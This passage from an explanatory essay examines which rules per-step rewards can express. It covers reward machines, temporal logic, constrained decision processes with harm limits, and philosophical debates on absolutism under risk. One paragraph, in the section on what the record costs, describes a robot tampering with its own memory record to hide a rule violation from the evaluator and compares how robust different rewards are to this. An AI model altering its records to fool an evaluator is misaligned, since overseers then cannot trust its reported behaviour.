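A per-step reward does better when the robot has a single known starting tile, away from the walls. The designer can give a reward of 1 for any move from the starting tile, for moving right on the tiles directly to its right, for moving up on the tiles directly above it, and likewise for left and down. Every other move gets 0. A robot that goes straight gets 1 at every step, and a robot that turns gets 0 at least once. This works because the robot's position shows which way it set off, so the state already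 contains the information needed to check the rule.

Abel and colleagues' claim still holds in this case, but for a less interesting reason. A policy that goes right along the starting row and would go up on tiles it never visits earns exactly as much as "always right", even though it isn't one of the four acceptable policies.

### Two towns and two suppliers

The proof of the theorem needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a buyer visits two towns in turn, starting in the first, and in each town buys from supplier 1 or supplier 2. The purchases do not affect the route. The buyer's employer does not want to depend on one supplier, so the buyer must use a different one in each town. Policy 12 means using supplier 1 in the first town and supplier 2 in the second. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22.

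Let w₁ and w₂ be the total discounted number of visits to each town. With a discount factor of 0.9 they are about 5.26 and 4.74, whatever the buyer purchases. Let r(town, supplier) be the reward for a purchase. The values of the four policies are

V(12) = w₁·r(1, 1) + w₂·r(2, 2)

V(21) = w₁·r(1, 2) + w₂·r(2, 1)

V(11) = w₁·r(1, 1) + w₂·r(2, 1)

V(22) = w₁·r(1, 2) + w₂·r(2, 2)

V(12) + V(21) and V(11) + V(22) each contain all four terms once, so the two sums are equal. Suppose 12 and 21 share the highest value, v. Then V(11) and V(22) add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, both equal v. So any reward that makes the two acceptable policies best also makes the other two best.

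Abel and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. This doesn't help here, because the values of 12 and 21 would then add up to more than those of 11 and 22, and the equation requires the two sums to be equal. The lenient standard does help with the rule "use supplier 1 at least once", which permits 11, 12 and 21. If those three have to tie for best, the equation gives 22 the same value, but if they only need higher values than 22, a reward of 1 for each purchase from supplier 1 is enough.

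Changing the discount factor or the route does not help either. If the buyer can reach the second town whichever supplier they use in the first, making 12 and 21 both optimal makes both suppliers a best choice in both towns, so all four patterns tie. If buying from supplier 1 kept the buyer in the first town forever, 11 and 12 would tie, because they differ only in a town the buyer never reaches. Similarly, 21 and 22 would tie if buying from supplier 2 kept the buyer there.

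The example also covers the other two kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies is an ordering of policies with only two grades. For trajectories, the designer can ask for two-step histories with different suppliers to rank above those with the same supplier, but the same sums show that the reward cannot express this ranking.

### A test for any given task

Abel and colleagues also give a method for testing whether a task has a per-step reward. It works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy does so. These counts depend only on the policy and the environment, so a computer can calculate them in advance, leaving only the rewards unknown.

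Every requirement of the task is then a linear condition on the rewards. All acceptable policies must have equal values, and each must beat every unacceptable policy by at least some margin ε. Linear programming finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no per-step reward can.

The robot on the floor has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to compare. Abel and colleagues therefore check only the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. For the direction rule, that is 4 × 100 × 3 = 1,200 policies. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If every acceptable policy beats the whole fringe, any such path from an unacceptable policy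 to an optimal one passes through the fringe. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, so every acceptable policy beats it too.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task if the designer can use any number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard when rewards must come from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, which is strong evidence against a fast general method. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that the test can also help diagnose a poor state description. If the test finds no reward, the description may be missing something the task depends on.

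They also used the test to estimate how common such failures are. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. Most environments had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. In nearly every condition, there were some sets that no per-step reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express was lower for larger sets and for sets whose policies differed more, and higher under the lenient standard. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Random sets of policies also have little in common with the rules people want agents to follow, so the results are weak evidence about how often a designer would run into the problem.

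When a reward does exist, an algorithm can learn effectively from it. Abel and colleagues asked for two very cautious policies in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. Under these policies, a robot next to the fire never moves in a direction where a slip could take it into the fire, and it relies on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of the two policies when given the reward from the linear program, but settled on slightly different behaviour when given the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

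### Several environments at once

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in can list the possible ones and put the conditions for all of them into one linear program. Abel and colleagues show that this program can have no solution even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

Their example has two rooms. The agent starts in either with equal probability, and the task is to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so an agent that does the task ends up in the first room and stays there. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the agent ends up in the second room. A reward for being in the first room therefore encourages the required actions only in the first environment.

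The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, the designer can assign a reward of 1 to action 1 in the first room and to action 2 in the second, and this reward works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions. The rule about staying able to leave the cellar is a related case, in which the right behaviour itself changes with the building.

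### The general condition

The linear program tests one task in one environment. Bowling and colleagues give a condition on preferences that does not mention any environment. They start from preferences between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over histories, and require the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One is independence, which the half-the-time rule for the lawn violates. The other three are:

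- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, the four axioms give every history a utility, u, but allow it to depend on the history in any way. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, restricts this. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the prospect A with t added at the front. For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all prospects A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two mixtures:

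- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the same first step to two prospects multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, a designer facing a fair coin toss between two histories doesn't care which one the extra step delays.

The theorem is that preferences match the expected sum of a per-step reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. In the main step of the proof, B is the empty history, with utility 0, so the equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A). Defining the reward r(t) as u(t) and applying the equation to each step of A in turn gives a discounted sum of rewards. The discount can vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than the constant factor in Abel and colleagues' model. Bowling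 and colleagues have published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, separately formalised the underlying theorem about the first four axioms in the same language.

The fifth axiom explains why the buyer's rule fails. Since γ(t) is never negative, a shared first step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. The buyer's employer needs a reversal, because supplier 2 is the better choice in the second town after a purchase from supplier 1 in the first, but the worse one after a purchase from supplier 2. The direction rule breaks the axiom in the same way, because "up" is better than "right" after a move up and worse after a move to the right.

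The robot with a single starting tile is different. Bowling and colleagues assume that a designer judges policies by the histories they produce, so two policies that produce identical histories must rank equally. A designer who accepts "always right" but rejects a policy that differs from it only on tiles the robot never visits breaks this assumption and none of the axioms. That seems a minor loss, as it's hard to see why anyone would care about moves that never happen. (Limits on expected harm, which violate independence, violate continuity too.)

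### Remembering one direction

The designer can fix the direction rule by adding the direction of the robot's first move to the state, with "none yet" as the value before it moves. This record has five possible values, so the 100 tiles become 500 states. A per-step reward that subtracts 1 for every move in a different direction from the recorded one now expresses the rule, wherever the robot starts. The preferences no longer reverse, because moving up when the recorded direction is "up" is now a different step from moving up when it is "right".

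A final-state reward, the weakest kind of objective, can also express this rule if the record has a sixth value, "rule broken". The robot's first turn sets this value, and nothing clears it. The 100 tiles and six values give 600 states. As long as each run ends, the designer can give 0 to every final state with the value "rule broken" and 1 to every other final state. With only the 100 tiles as states, no per-step reward could express the rule.

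In the buyer's case, the reward has to depend on a record that includes the supplier used in the first town. The buyer can obey the rule without seeing that record, since the plan "supplier 1 here, supplier 2 there" is easy to follow without any memory.

Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case with money. A coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. The designer scores policies by their average total minus some multiple of its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1, which scores higher if the multiple is above 2. The best choice then depends on the coin, and no per-step reward can produce that policy unless the state records the result of the toss.

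Bowling and colleagues credit the general form of this repair to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). It works for any rule that a *finite automaton* can check. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, reads events one at a time, moves between states according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. If an automaton with m internal states can check a rule, the designer can add the automaton's internal state to the description of the world. The new description has at most m times as many states, and a final-state reward can then separate accepted sequences from rejected ones.

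Finite automata can check the order of events, repetition, and limits such as "at most three crossings of the lawn". They can't count without an upper bound. For example, no finite automaton can check the rule "bring back as many tools as you borrowed" if the number of tools has no limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) handles such rules by letting the checking device store numbers in variables. In one of its examples, an agent that moves some distance north must then move the same distance south. With such variables, the number of possible records can be infinite. For runs of a fixed length, a finite automaton is always enough, but longer runs may need a larger one.

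### Knock before entering

Suppose a robot delivers medicine in a care home and must knock before entering a resident's room. A *reward machine* is a convenient way to write this down. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite state machine that specifies a reward function and makes its structure visible to the agent. At each step, the machine's internal state determines which rewards apply. For one room, it needs two internal states:

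| Internal state | Event | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knocked | The robot knocks | Knocked | 0 |
| Not knocked | The robot enters | Not knocked | −10 |
| Knocked | The robot enters | Not knocked | 0 |

Any other event leaves the internal state unchanged, and the reward for delivering the medicine is added separately. Entering resets the machine, so the robot has to knock again on its next visit.

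Unlike the buyer, this robot needs the record to obey the rule. With a deterministic policy based only on its being at the door, it would either knock forever or walk straight in.

*Linear temporal logic* is a way to write the same rule as a formula. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until*. A first attempt is

(not enter) until knock

In the standard definition, "until" also requires the knock to happen at some point, so a robot that stays at its charging station all day breaks the rule. If the owner doesn't mind that, the formula should be

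((not enter) until knock) or (always not enter)

This covers only the first visit. To cover later visits, the designer has to require the same condition each time the robot leaves a room. A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and the usual objective is to maximise the probability that it is true.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including per-step rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express, in every environment, every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the 17 can each express something that none of the other four can: reward machines, temporal logic, long-run average reward, rewards adjusted for how random the agent's choices are, and functions of the expected return, such as "at least 0.5".

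The care-home robot illustrates the gaps between the first three. Suppose the owner ranks three robots. The best one knocks and delivers the medicine, the next never leaves its charging station, and the worst delivers the medicine but never knocks. If nothing is random, each robot produces one trajectory. A formula is either true or false of each trajectory, so at least two of the robots must tie, whereas a reward machine can rank all three.

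Temporal logic can express a stricter prohibition than a reward machine can. Suppose the robot makes visits for ever, and on each visit it has a one in a thousand chance of entering without knocking. It will almost certainly do so eventually, so the probability that it satisfies "never enter without knocking" is 0, while for a robot that always knocks the probability is 1. A reward machine with discounting can't express this jump from 0 to 1, because its objective changes gradually with the policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one visit per step, the expected discounted number of offences is 0.1, and it shrinks towards 0 as the robot knocks more reliably.

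The strict version may be what the owner means by "never", but it would be a poor training signal because a robot that fails to knock once in a million visits gets the same score as one that never knocks.

Long-run average reward depends only on behaviour that continues indefinitely. A robot that enters without knocking every day for its first year and then always knocks gets the same score as one that knocked from the start.

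Some of the most expressive objectives on the list are hard to use. Subramani and colleagues prove that per-step rewards become as expressive as trajectory rewards if the designer can apply any function to the total return. The designer chooses the rewards and the discount so that no two trajectories have the same return. For example, the robot on the tiled floor could earn 1 for a move to the right, 2 for up, 3 for left and 4 for down, with a discount factor of 0.1. Moving right and then up twice returns 1 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.22. The digits of the return record every move in order, so a function of the return can reward only returns whose digits are all the same. But this function would treat 1.11 and 1.12 as completely different, and an ordinary learning algorithm would have great difficulty with it.

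Subramani and colleagues did not study which objectives are practical to optimise, though they suspect that the most expressive ones are not. They also considered only policies that depend on the current state of the environment. Their comparison therefore excludes a robot whose actions depend on whether it has knocked, unless the environment's state includes that fact.

### What the record costs

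A longer record means more states to learn about. In a care home with twenty rooms, a state that records whether the robot has knocked on each door has 2²⁰ possible records, just over a million. If it records only the last door the robot knocked on, there are 21. This shorter record supports a slightly different rule, because a robot that knocks at two doors in a row has to knock at the first one again before going in. That may be acceptable or even better, but the designer has to notice the difference. The numbers of possible records for separate rules multiply, so a robot that also had to keep to one direction could need six times as many states.

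Reward machines partly offset this drawback. Because the agent has access to the machine's structure, it can learn more from each experience. After entering a room, the robot can compute what the same step would have earned if it had knocked and if it had not, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that using the machine's structure in ways like this led to faster learning and better policies.

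If the agent can't see the record, its rewards will seem random, because the same action is sometimes penalized and sometimes not in situations that look the same to the agent. Donnelly and colleagues found this problem in an earlier system that hid the record from its agents. When they showed the agents the record, the agents got better at learning tasks that depend on the past.

The designer also has to know in advance what to record. As *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains, a reward machine relies on a *labelling function*, which takes the raw data at each step and determines which of a fixed list of events have happened. For the care-home robot, someone has to define "knock". If the definition is "the hand touches the door", a tap that nobody could hear counts. If the owner also wants the robot to wait for an answer, the list needs an event for the answer, and perhaps a timeout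 for residents who don't reply. With a complete log, which a language model's transcript comes close to being, the designer doesn't have to choose what to record, but someone still has to define which parts count as a knock.

In the formal model, the record changes only as its table prescribes. In a real robot, the record is data in a computer, and the agent may be able to change it. Abel and colleagues mention tampering among the known problems with rewards, but their model does not include it. Suppose the robot on the tiled floor turns a corner and then resets "rule broken" to "right". If the evaluator sees only the altered record, a final-state reward gives this robot the same score as one that never turned. A per-step penalty is more robust, because the robot has already received it by the time it resets the record. The penalty still fails if the robot changes the remembered direction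 before it turns.

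## The delivery robot: limits on the chance of harm

Some rules limit the chance of harm. Like the rule about taking the path at least half the time, they concern a frequency, so a record of one trip cannot show whether a robot obeys them.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes across a hospital. The fast route runs through a busy corridor and earns a reward of 10, but the robot hurts someone on 4 per cent of trips by that route. The slow route earns 6 and harms nobody. The hospital sets a limit of 1 per cent, so the expected number of harms per trip must not exceed 0.01.

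### A quarter of the trips

Let q be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected reward is 10q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 4q, and its expected harm is 0.04q. The limit therefore allows any q up to 0.25. Since the expected reward rises with q, the best permitted policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of 7.

A problem of this form, maximising one expected total while keeping another within a limit, is called a *constrained decision process*. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard textbook. When the environment is small and known, these problems are not hard to solve with linear programming, because the expected reward and the expected harm are both linear in the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The best values for these numbers determine a policy. With a single limit,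 there is always a best policy that chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state.

The difficulty is in stating the problem as a reward. The obvious attempt is to subtract a fixed penalty for each harm:

| Penalty per harm | Always slow | Fast a quarter of the time | Always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 150 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |

With a penalty below 100 the fast route has the higher value, above 100 the slow route does, and at exactly 100 every mixture of the two has the same value. No penalty therefore makes the right policy the only optimal one. A more elaborate trajectory reward doesn't help, because a policy's value is still linear in q, so it is either highest at one end or the same everywhere. The hospital's limit therefore belongs at the fourth level, with the half-the-time rule.

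The designer can get the right behaviour by having the robot roll a four-sided die before each trip and recording the result in the state. A penalty of 5 for taking the fast route on any roll other than 1 makes "fast on a 1, otherwise slow" the best policy, which earns 7. But "fast on a 2, otherwise slow" scores lower under this reward, although it is just as quick and safe. The designer also has to work out in advance that the robot should take the fast route on a quarter of trips. If the corridor gets busier and the risk doubles to 8 per cent, the right share falls to an eighth, but the best policy under this reward still takes the fast route on a quarter of trips.

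### The price of a harm

The usual tool for such problems is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price λ on exceeding the limit. For the robot, the expression to study is

6 + 4q − λ(0.04q − 0.01)

For each λ, the robot chooses the q that maximizes this expression. If λ is below 100, it chooses q = 1 and the expression equals 10 − 0.03λ, which is more than 7. If λ is above 100, it chooses q = 0 and the expression equals 6 + 0.01λ, which is also more than 7. The lowest value is 7, at λ = 100, and the best permitted policy earns the same amount.

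So the designer can use the multiplier to calculate the best achievable reward without first finding the policy. The multiplier also gives the exchange rate between reward and harm. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 per cent would let the robot take the fast route half the time and earn 8, which is one more unit of reward for an extra 0.01 harms, or 100 units per harm.

The multiplier does not determine which policy to use, because at λ = 100 the expression equals 7 for every q. That includes q = 1, where the chance of harm is four times the limit. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that one generally cannot solve a constrained problem by building the limit into a single reward.

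Learning algorithms often adjust λ during training, raising it when the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it when the robot stays below it. A round of fast trips exceeds the limit by 0.03, and a round of slow trips stays below it by 0.01. If λ changes in proportion to these amounts, one fast round raises it as much as three slow rounds lower it, so over time the robot takes the fast route in about one round out of four. The average over rounds is right, but each round's policy is either "always fast" or "always slow", so an engineer who stops the training and installs the latest policy gets one of those two. To get the right policy, the engineer has to keep the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each trip.

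A fixed penalty can fail even if the hospital bans choosing routes by coin toss. Suppose it opens a third route with a reward of 6.5 and a 0.9 per cent chance of harm, which is now the best single route within the limit. The third route beats the slow route only if the penalty per harm is below about 56, and beats the fast route only if the penalty is above about 113, so no fixed penalty makes it the best choice. A reward of 1 for taking the third route and 0 for the others would work, and Skalse and Abate note that some per-step reward can make any one deterministic policy optimal. But to write that reward, the designer must already know which route is best within the limit.

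### Preferences that jump

Bowling and colleagues argue that limits on the chance of harm can violate two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence and continuity. The hospital's preferences violate both.

The hospital prefers "always slow" to "always fast", because "always fast" breaks the limit. If each is mixed with "always slow" in a ratio of one to three, the first mixture is still "always slow" and earns 6. The second takes the fast route a quarter of the time, stays within the limit and earns 7. The hospital therefore prefers the second mixture, and this reversal of its preference violates independence.

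Let A be the quarter policy, B "always slow" and C "always fast", which the hospital ranks last. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. With none of C, the mixture is A, which is better than B. Adding any of C pushes the share of fast trips above a quarter and breaks the limit, so the mixture is worse than B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so the ranking violates continuity.

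The reversal matters if the robot replans after rolling. Suppose it rolls a 1, so its plan sends it into the busy corridor. If it solves the same problem again, it finds that the fast route carries a 4 per cent risk, which is over the limit, so it goes back to the best permitted policy and rolls again. A robot that does this after every 1 never takes the fast route and earns 6. The designer can prevent this by recording the remaining risk allowance in the state. The allowance starts at 1 per cent and becomes 4 per cent after a 1 and zero after any other roll, so its average is still 1 per cent.

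### Several goals and one number

The hospital cares about speed and safety. Skalse and Abate study the general case, in which a designer uses some rule to combine several rewards into one ranking of policies. In their version of a limit, every policy within the limit ranks above every policy over it. Policies within the limit rank by task reward, and the rest rank by how far they exceed it, with smaller excesses ranking higher. For the robot, policies rank higher as q rises from 0 to 0.25. Policies with q above 0.25 rank below all of these, and they rank lower as q increases.

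They proved that if any per-step reward reproduces such a combined ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so only weighted sums need to be checked. For the robot, the weighted sums that count speed in favour and harm against are the fixed penalties in the table above, apart from a change of scale. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

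A limit therefore has no equivalent reward except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the safest policies are also the fastest. Strict priorities generally have no equivalent reward either, and nor does the rule "judge a policy by whichever goal it serves worst". Suppose the robot serves two wards and can make one delivery a day. Always serving one ward leaves the other with nothing, while an even split gives each ward half the deliveries. The even split is best under the rule, but its value under any reward is the average of the values of the two policies that always serve one ward, so it can't be higher than both.

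These results concern the ranking of all policies. As the third route showed, picking out a single deterministic policy is much easier. That does not help when the hospital has only the original two routes, because the best policy is then a mixture of the two.

Risk aversion is easier to express with a reward than a limit on the chance of harm is. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and 0 the other half. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists often model this preference with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises. If utility is the square root of the total, the first policy averages about 2.24 and the second about 1.66. A trajectory reward can express this preference by giving each history the square root of its total.

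The score is the square root of the robot's total earnings, so a first delivery worth 5 adds 2.24 and a second of the same value adds only 0.93. A per-step reward for a delivery would therefore have to depend on what the robot has already earned. Skalse and Abate proved that per-step rewards generally can't reproduce a ranking based on a curved function of the return. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem for risk aversion but not for a limit on expected harm.

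### How large is large enough?

A total ban on harm looks easier to express than a limit of 1 per cent. If the hospital tolerates no harm, "always slow" is the only permitted policy, and it ranks first under any penalty above 100.

The figure of 100 is specific to this hospital. It is the 4 units the robot gains by taking the fast route, divided by the 0.04 chance of harm. In general, suppose a forbidden policy gains 0.5 over the best permitted one and leads to a violation with probability p. With a penalty of K, the robot gains 0.5 and loses pK on average. The ban holds only if

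K > 0.5/p

The penalty must exceed 12.5 when p is 0.04, 500 when p is one in a thousand, and 500,000 when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough for every environment. But a known environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, so some finite penalty is large enough for it. This is why a large enough penalty could enforce a strict priority in the lawn example.

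A designer who doesn't know the environment might choose a huge penalty to be safe, say a million. In a hospital where even the slow route has a one in ten thousand chance of hurting someone, the expected penalty for a slow trip is 100. The reward is only 6, so the robot never leaves its charging station. In a building where the fast route has a one in ten million chance of harm, the same penalty is too small to keep the robot off that route, because the expected penalty is only 0.1.

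### Infinite penalties and ignored risks

The same arithmetic comes up when moral philosophers discuss *absolutism*, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however good the consequences. Absolutists still have to decide whether acts that might kill someone, such as driving to work, are permissible.

Where no finite penalty is large enough, an infinite one also fails unless some option carries no risk at all, like the slow route in the first hospital. As Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory*, any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a one in a billion risk of killing has the same expected value as a certain killing. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, adds a further problem for theories that also give infinite value to fulfilling an obligation. If every option has some chance of fulfilling an obligation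 and some chance of violating one, every expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

A lexicographic ranking avoids the infinities. The agent first minimises the chance of a violation and considers everything else only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so the agent's other goals hardly ever affect its choices. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, described such an agent as having to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Infinite values typically violate continuity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, and so do strict priorities.

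Some absolutists propose that agents should ignore any possibility whose probability is below a threshold. Barrington objects that the verdict then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Boris and Doris are military commanders with a duty not to kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and the threshold is 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. That possibility is above the threshold, so Boris may not fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit either a building with 99 people in it or one with 101, and the probability of hitting each is 0.002. Both possibilities are below the threshold, so Doris ignores them and fires. The chance of a disaster is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of deaths, 0.4. Dividing the outcomes finely enough would let an agent ignore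 any risk, however large.

Lowering the threshold when there are more possibilities creates a new problem. Suppose a successful test also enters the commander in a lottery with many different prizes. Success is now divided into many outcomes, each unlikely, and the threshold has to fall so that the commander doesn't ignore them. It may fall below the chance of a disaster that the commander could previously ignore. A test that was permitted would then be forbidden, even though the lottery only made it more attractive.

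Ignoring small risks also means ignoring the differences between them. In another of Barrington's cases, a doctor may disregard risks below one in 500,000. One dose of a vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, while a dose the doctor has dyed pink for fun has a one in a million chance. The theory treats the two doses as equally good.

### Two skiers

Boris and Doris get the same answer if the threshold applies to an act's total probability of breaking the rule. But an agent who treats every total below the threshold as zero still can't tell the two vaccines apart. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised another problem for this version in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*.

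A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat by accident. Nobody can be sure whether the skier is acting deliberately. Suppose the theory permits shooting if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10 per cent, and the chance that this skier is innocent is 8 per cent. Shooting is then permissible. Now add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people and has a separate 8 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is permissible by itself, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

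Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the constraint protects individuals, so whether a shot is permissible depends on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to their own risk of being killed while innocent, which is 8 per cent however many others are in danger. On this view, no individual faces the 15 per cent risk, and both shots remain permissible.

Huemer (2010) objects in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this reply ignores the number of people who suffer. In his example, a soldier in a just war can choose among three ways of ending it, each of which would save many times more people than it would kill. The rule is that nobody may face more than a 10 per cent risk of being wrongly killed.

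| Tactic | Highest risk to one person | Innocent deaths on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants may all be civilians | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids only the first. Choosing the victims by lottery keeps each person's risk within the rule's limit, although a million people are certain to die.

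Huemer argues that without the appeal to individuals, a threshold violates the principle that two rights don't make a wrong. On this principle, if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, doing both is permissible. An absolutist could say that the second shot stops being permissible after the first, because the threshold covers the whole series. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is one in ten thousand if the threshold is 10 per cent. Over a million convictions, up to 100 innocent people would go to prison on average, and the chance of convicting at least one could be close to certainty. A threshold on the whole series therefore rules out almost any system of criminal justice. If each juror has a separate threshold instead, the standard of proof depends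 on which trials the jurors have sat through before.

A designer who sets a limit for a robot must make the same choice about which risks to add up. A limit of 1 per cent per trip allows a robot that makes 10,000 trips a year to hurt 100 people a year on average. A limit of 1 per cent per year allows the robot to take the fast route once every four years. A constrained decision process gives a definite answer once the designer has chosen the period, but the mathematics does not determine which period to choose.

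### In defence of absolutism

Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to defend thresholds against the charge that they are arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Choosing a dominated option is hard to justify under almost any theory of rational choice.

In Tarsney's example, a person has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that afternoon. If they promised, painting has infinite positive value and going to the game has infinite negative value. If they didn't, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, so it dominates if it is also at least as likely as the game to be worth 20 or more. Painting is worth that much only if there was a promise, and the game only if there wasn't. Painting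 therefore dominates exactly when the probability of a promise is at least 0.5.

This gives a principled reason for the threshold, and the infinities cause no problems because nobody multiplies them by anything. However, 0.5 is very lax. By this standard alone, a judge could punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and the robot could always take the fast route. Tarsney presents the 0.5 threshold as a minimum that absolutists can add to.

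For the skiers, Tarsney suggests assessing each choice separately. A pair of choices is permissible if each choice is, even if the agent carries out both with one bullet. But if the agent can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, with a 15 per cent risk, and it is forbidden. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive, since it makes shooting both permissible only if the agent could also have shot just one.

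Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, asks which kinds of absolutism can handle risk. One kind forbids an act because of its own features, whatever the alternatives, and so needs some fixed threshold. Lee-Stronach proves that no such theory can meet four conditions at once: always give a verdict, permit some risks, forbid others, and judge a series of acts the same way whether it is described as many acts or as one. But a theory can meet all four if it compares the available acts and never lets good results outweigh a wrong. It can do this by using the lexicographic ranking or by capping the value of good results when they conflict with a duty. Lee-Stronach justifies the cap on the grounds that the worth of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve it, so happiness that a society gains by torturing a child counts for less, or for nothing.

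The ceiling is easy to translate into rewards. If the robot's deliveries are worth at most 10 in total and each harm subtracts 1,000, no delivery justifies a risk of harm above 1 per cent. This is an ordinary expected reward, so it satisfies independence and continuity, and a trajectory reward can express it. But it does not reproduce the hospital's limit, because under this reward the robot never takes the fast route.

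Barrington points out that a ceiling distorts choices near it. Suppose saving one life is worth 1 million units, but the total for saving lives can never exceed 5 million. A charity president who is about to save 5 million people by going to work can save one more by driving a cleaner car, which costs a dollar extra. After the first life, the remaining lives together add less than 4 million units, so each adds less than 0.8 on average, and the last ones add much less. If a dollar is worth 1 unit, then under this ceiling the president should keep the dollar rather than save the extra life.

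### Filter first, then maximise

Barrington's own proposal is *filtered maximisation*. Each outcome gets a *duty value*, which measures how badly the agent violates a duty in it. The agent first discards every act whose expected duty value is below a threshold, then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value. If killing a person has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, the agent discards any act with more than a one in ten thousand chance of killing someone, whatever else the act might achieve. Driving a well-maintained car with a one in a million chance of killing someone has an expected duty value of −10, so the agent may still choose it.

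The possible killing still counts in the second step, so the commuter drives that car only if getting to work is worth more than 10, and prefers a safer self-driving car that is otherwise the same. This corrects the mistake about the pink vaccine. The theory also treats Boris and Doris alike, because it adds up expected deaths however the outcomes are divided.

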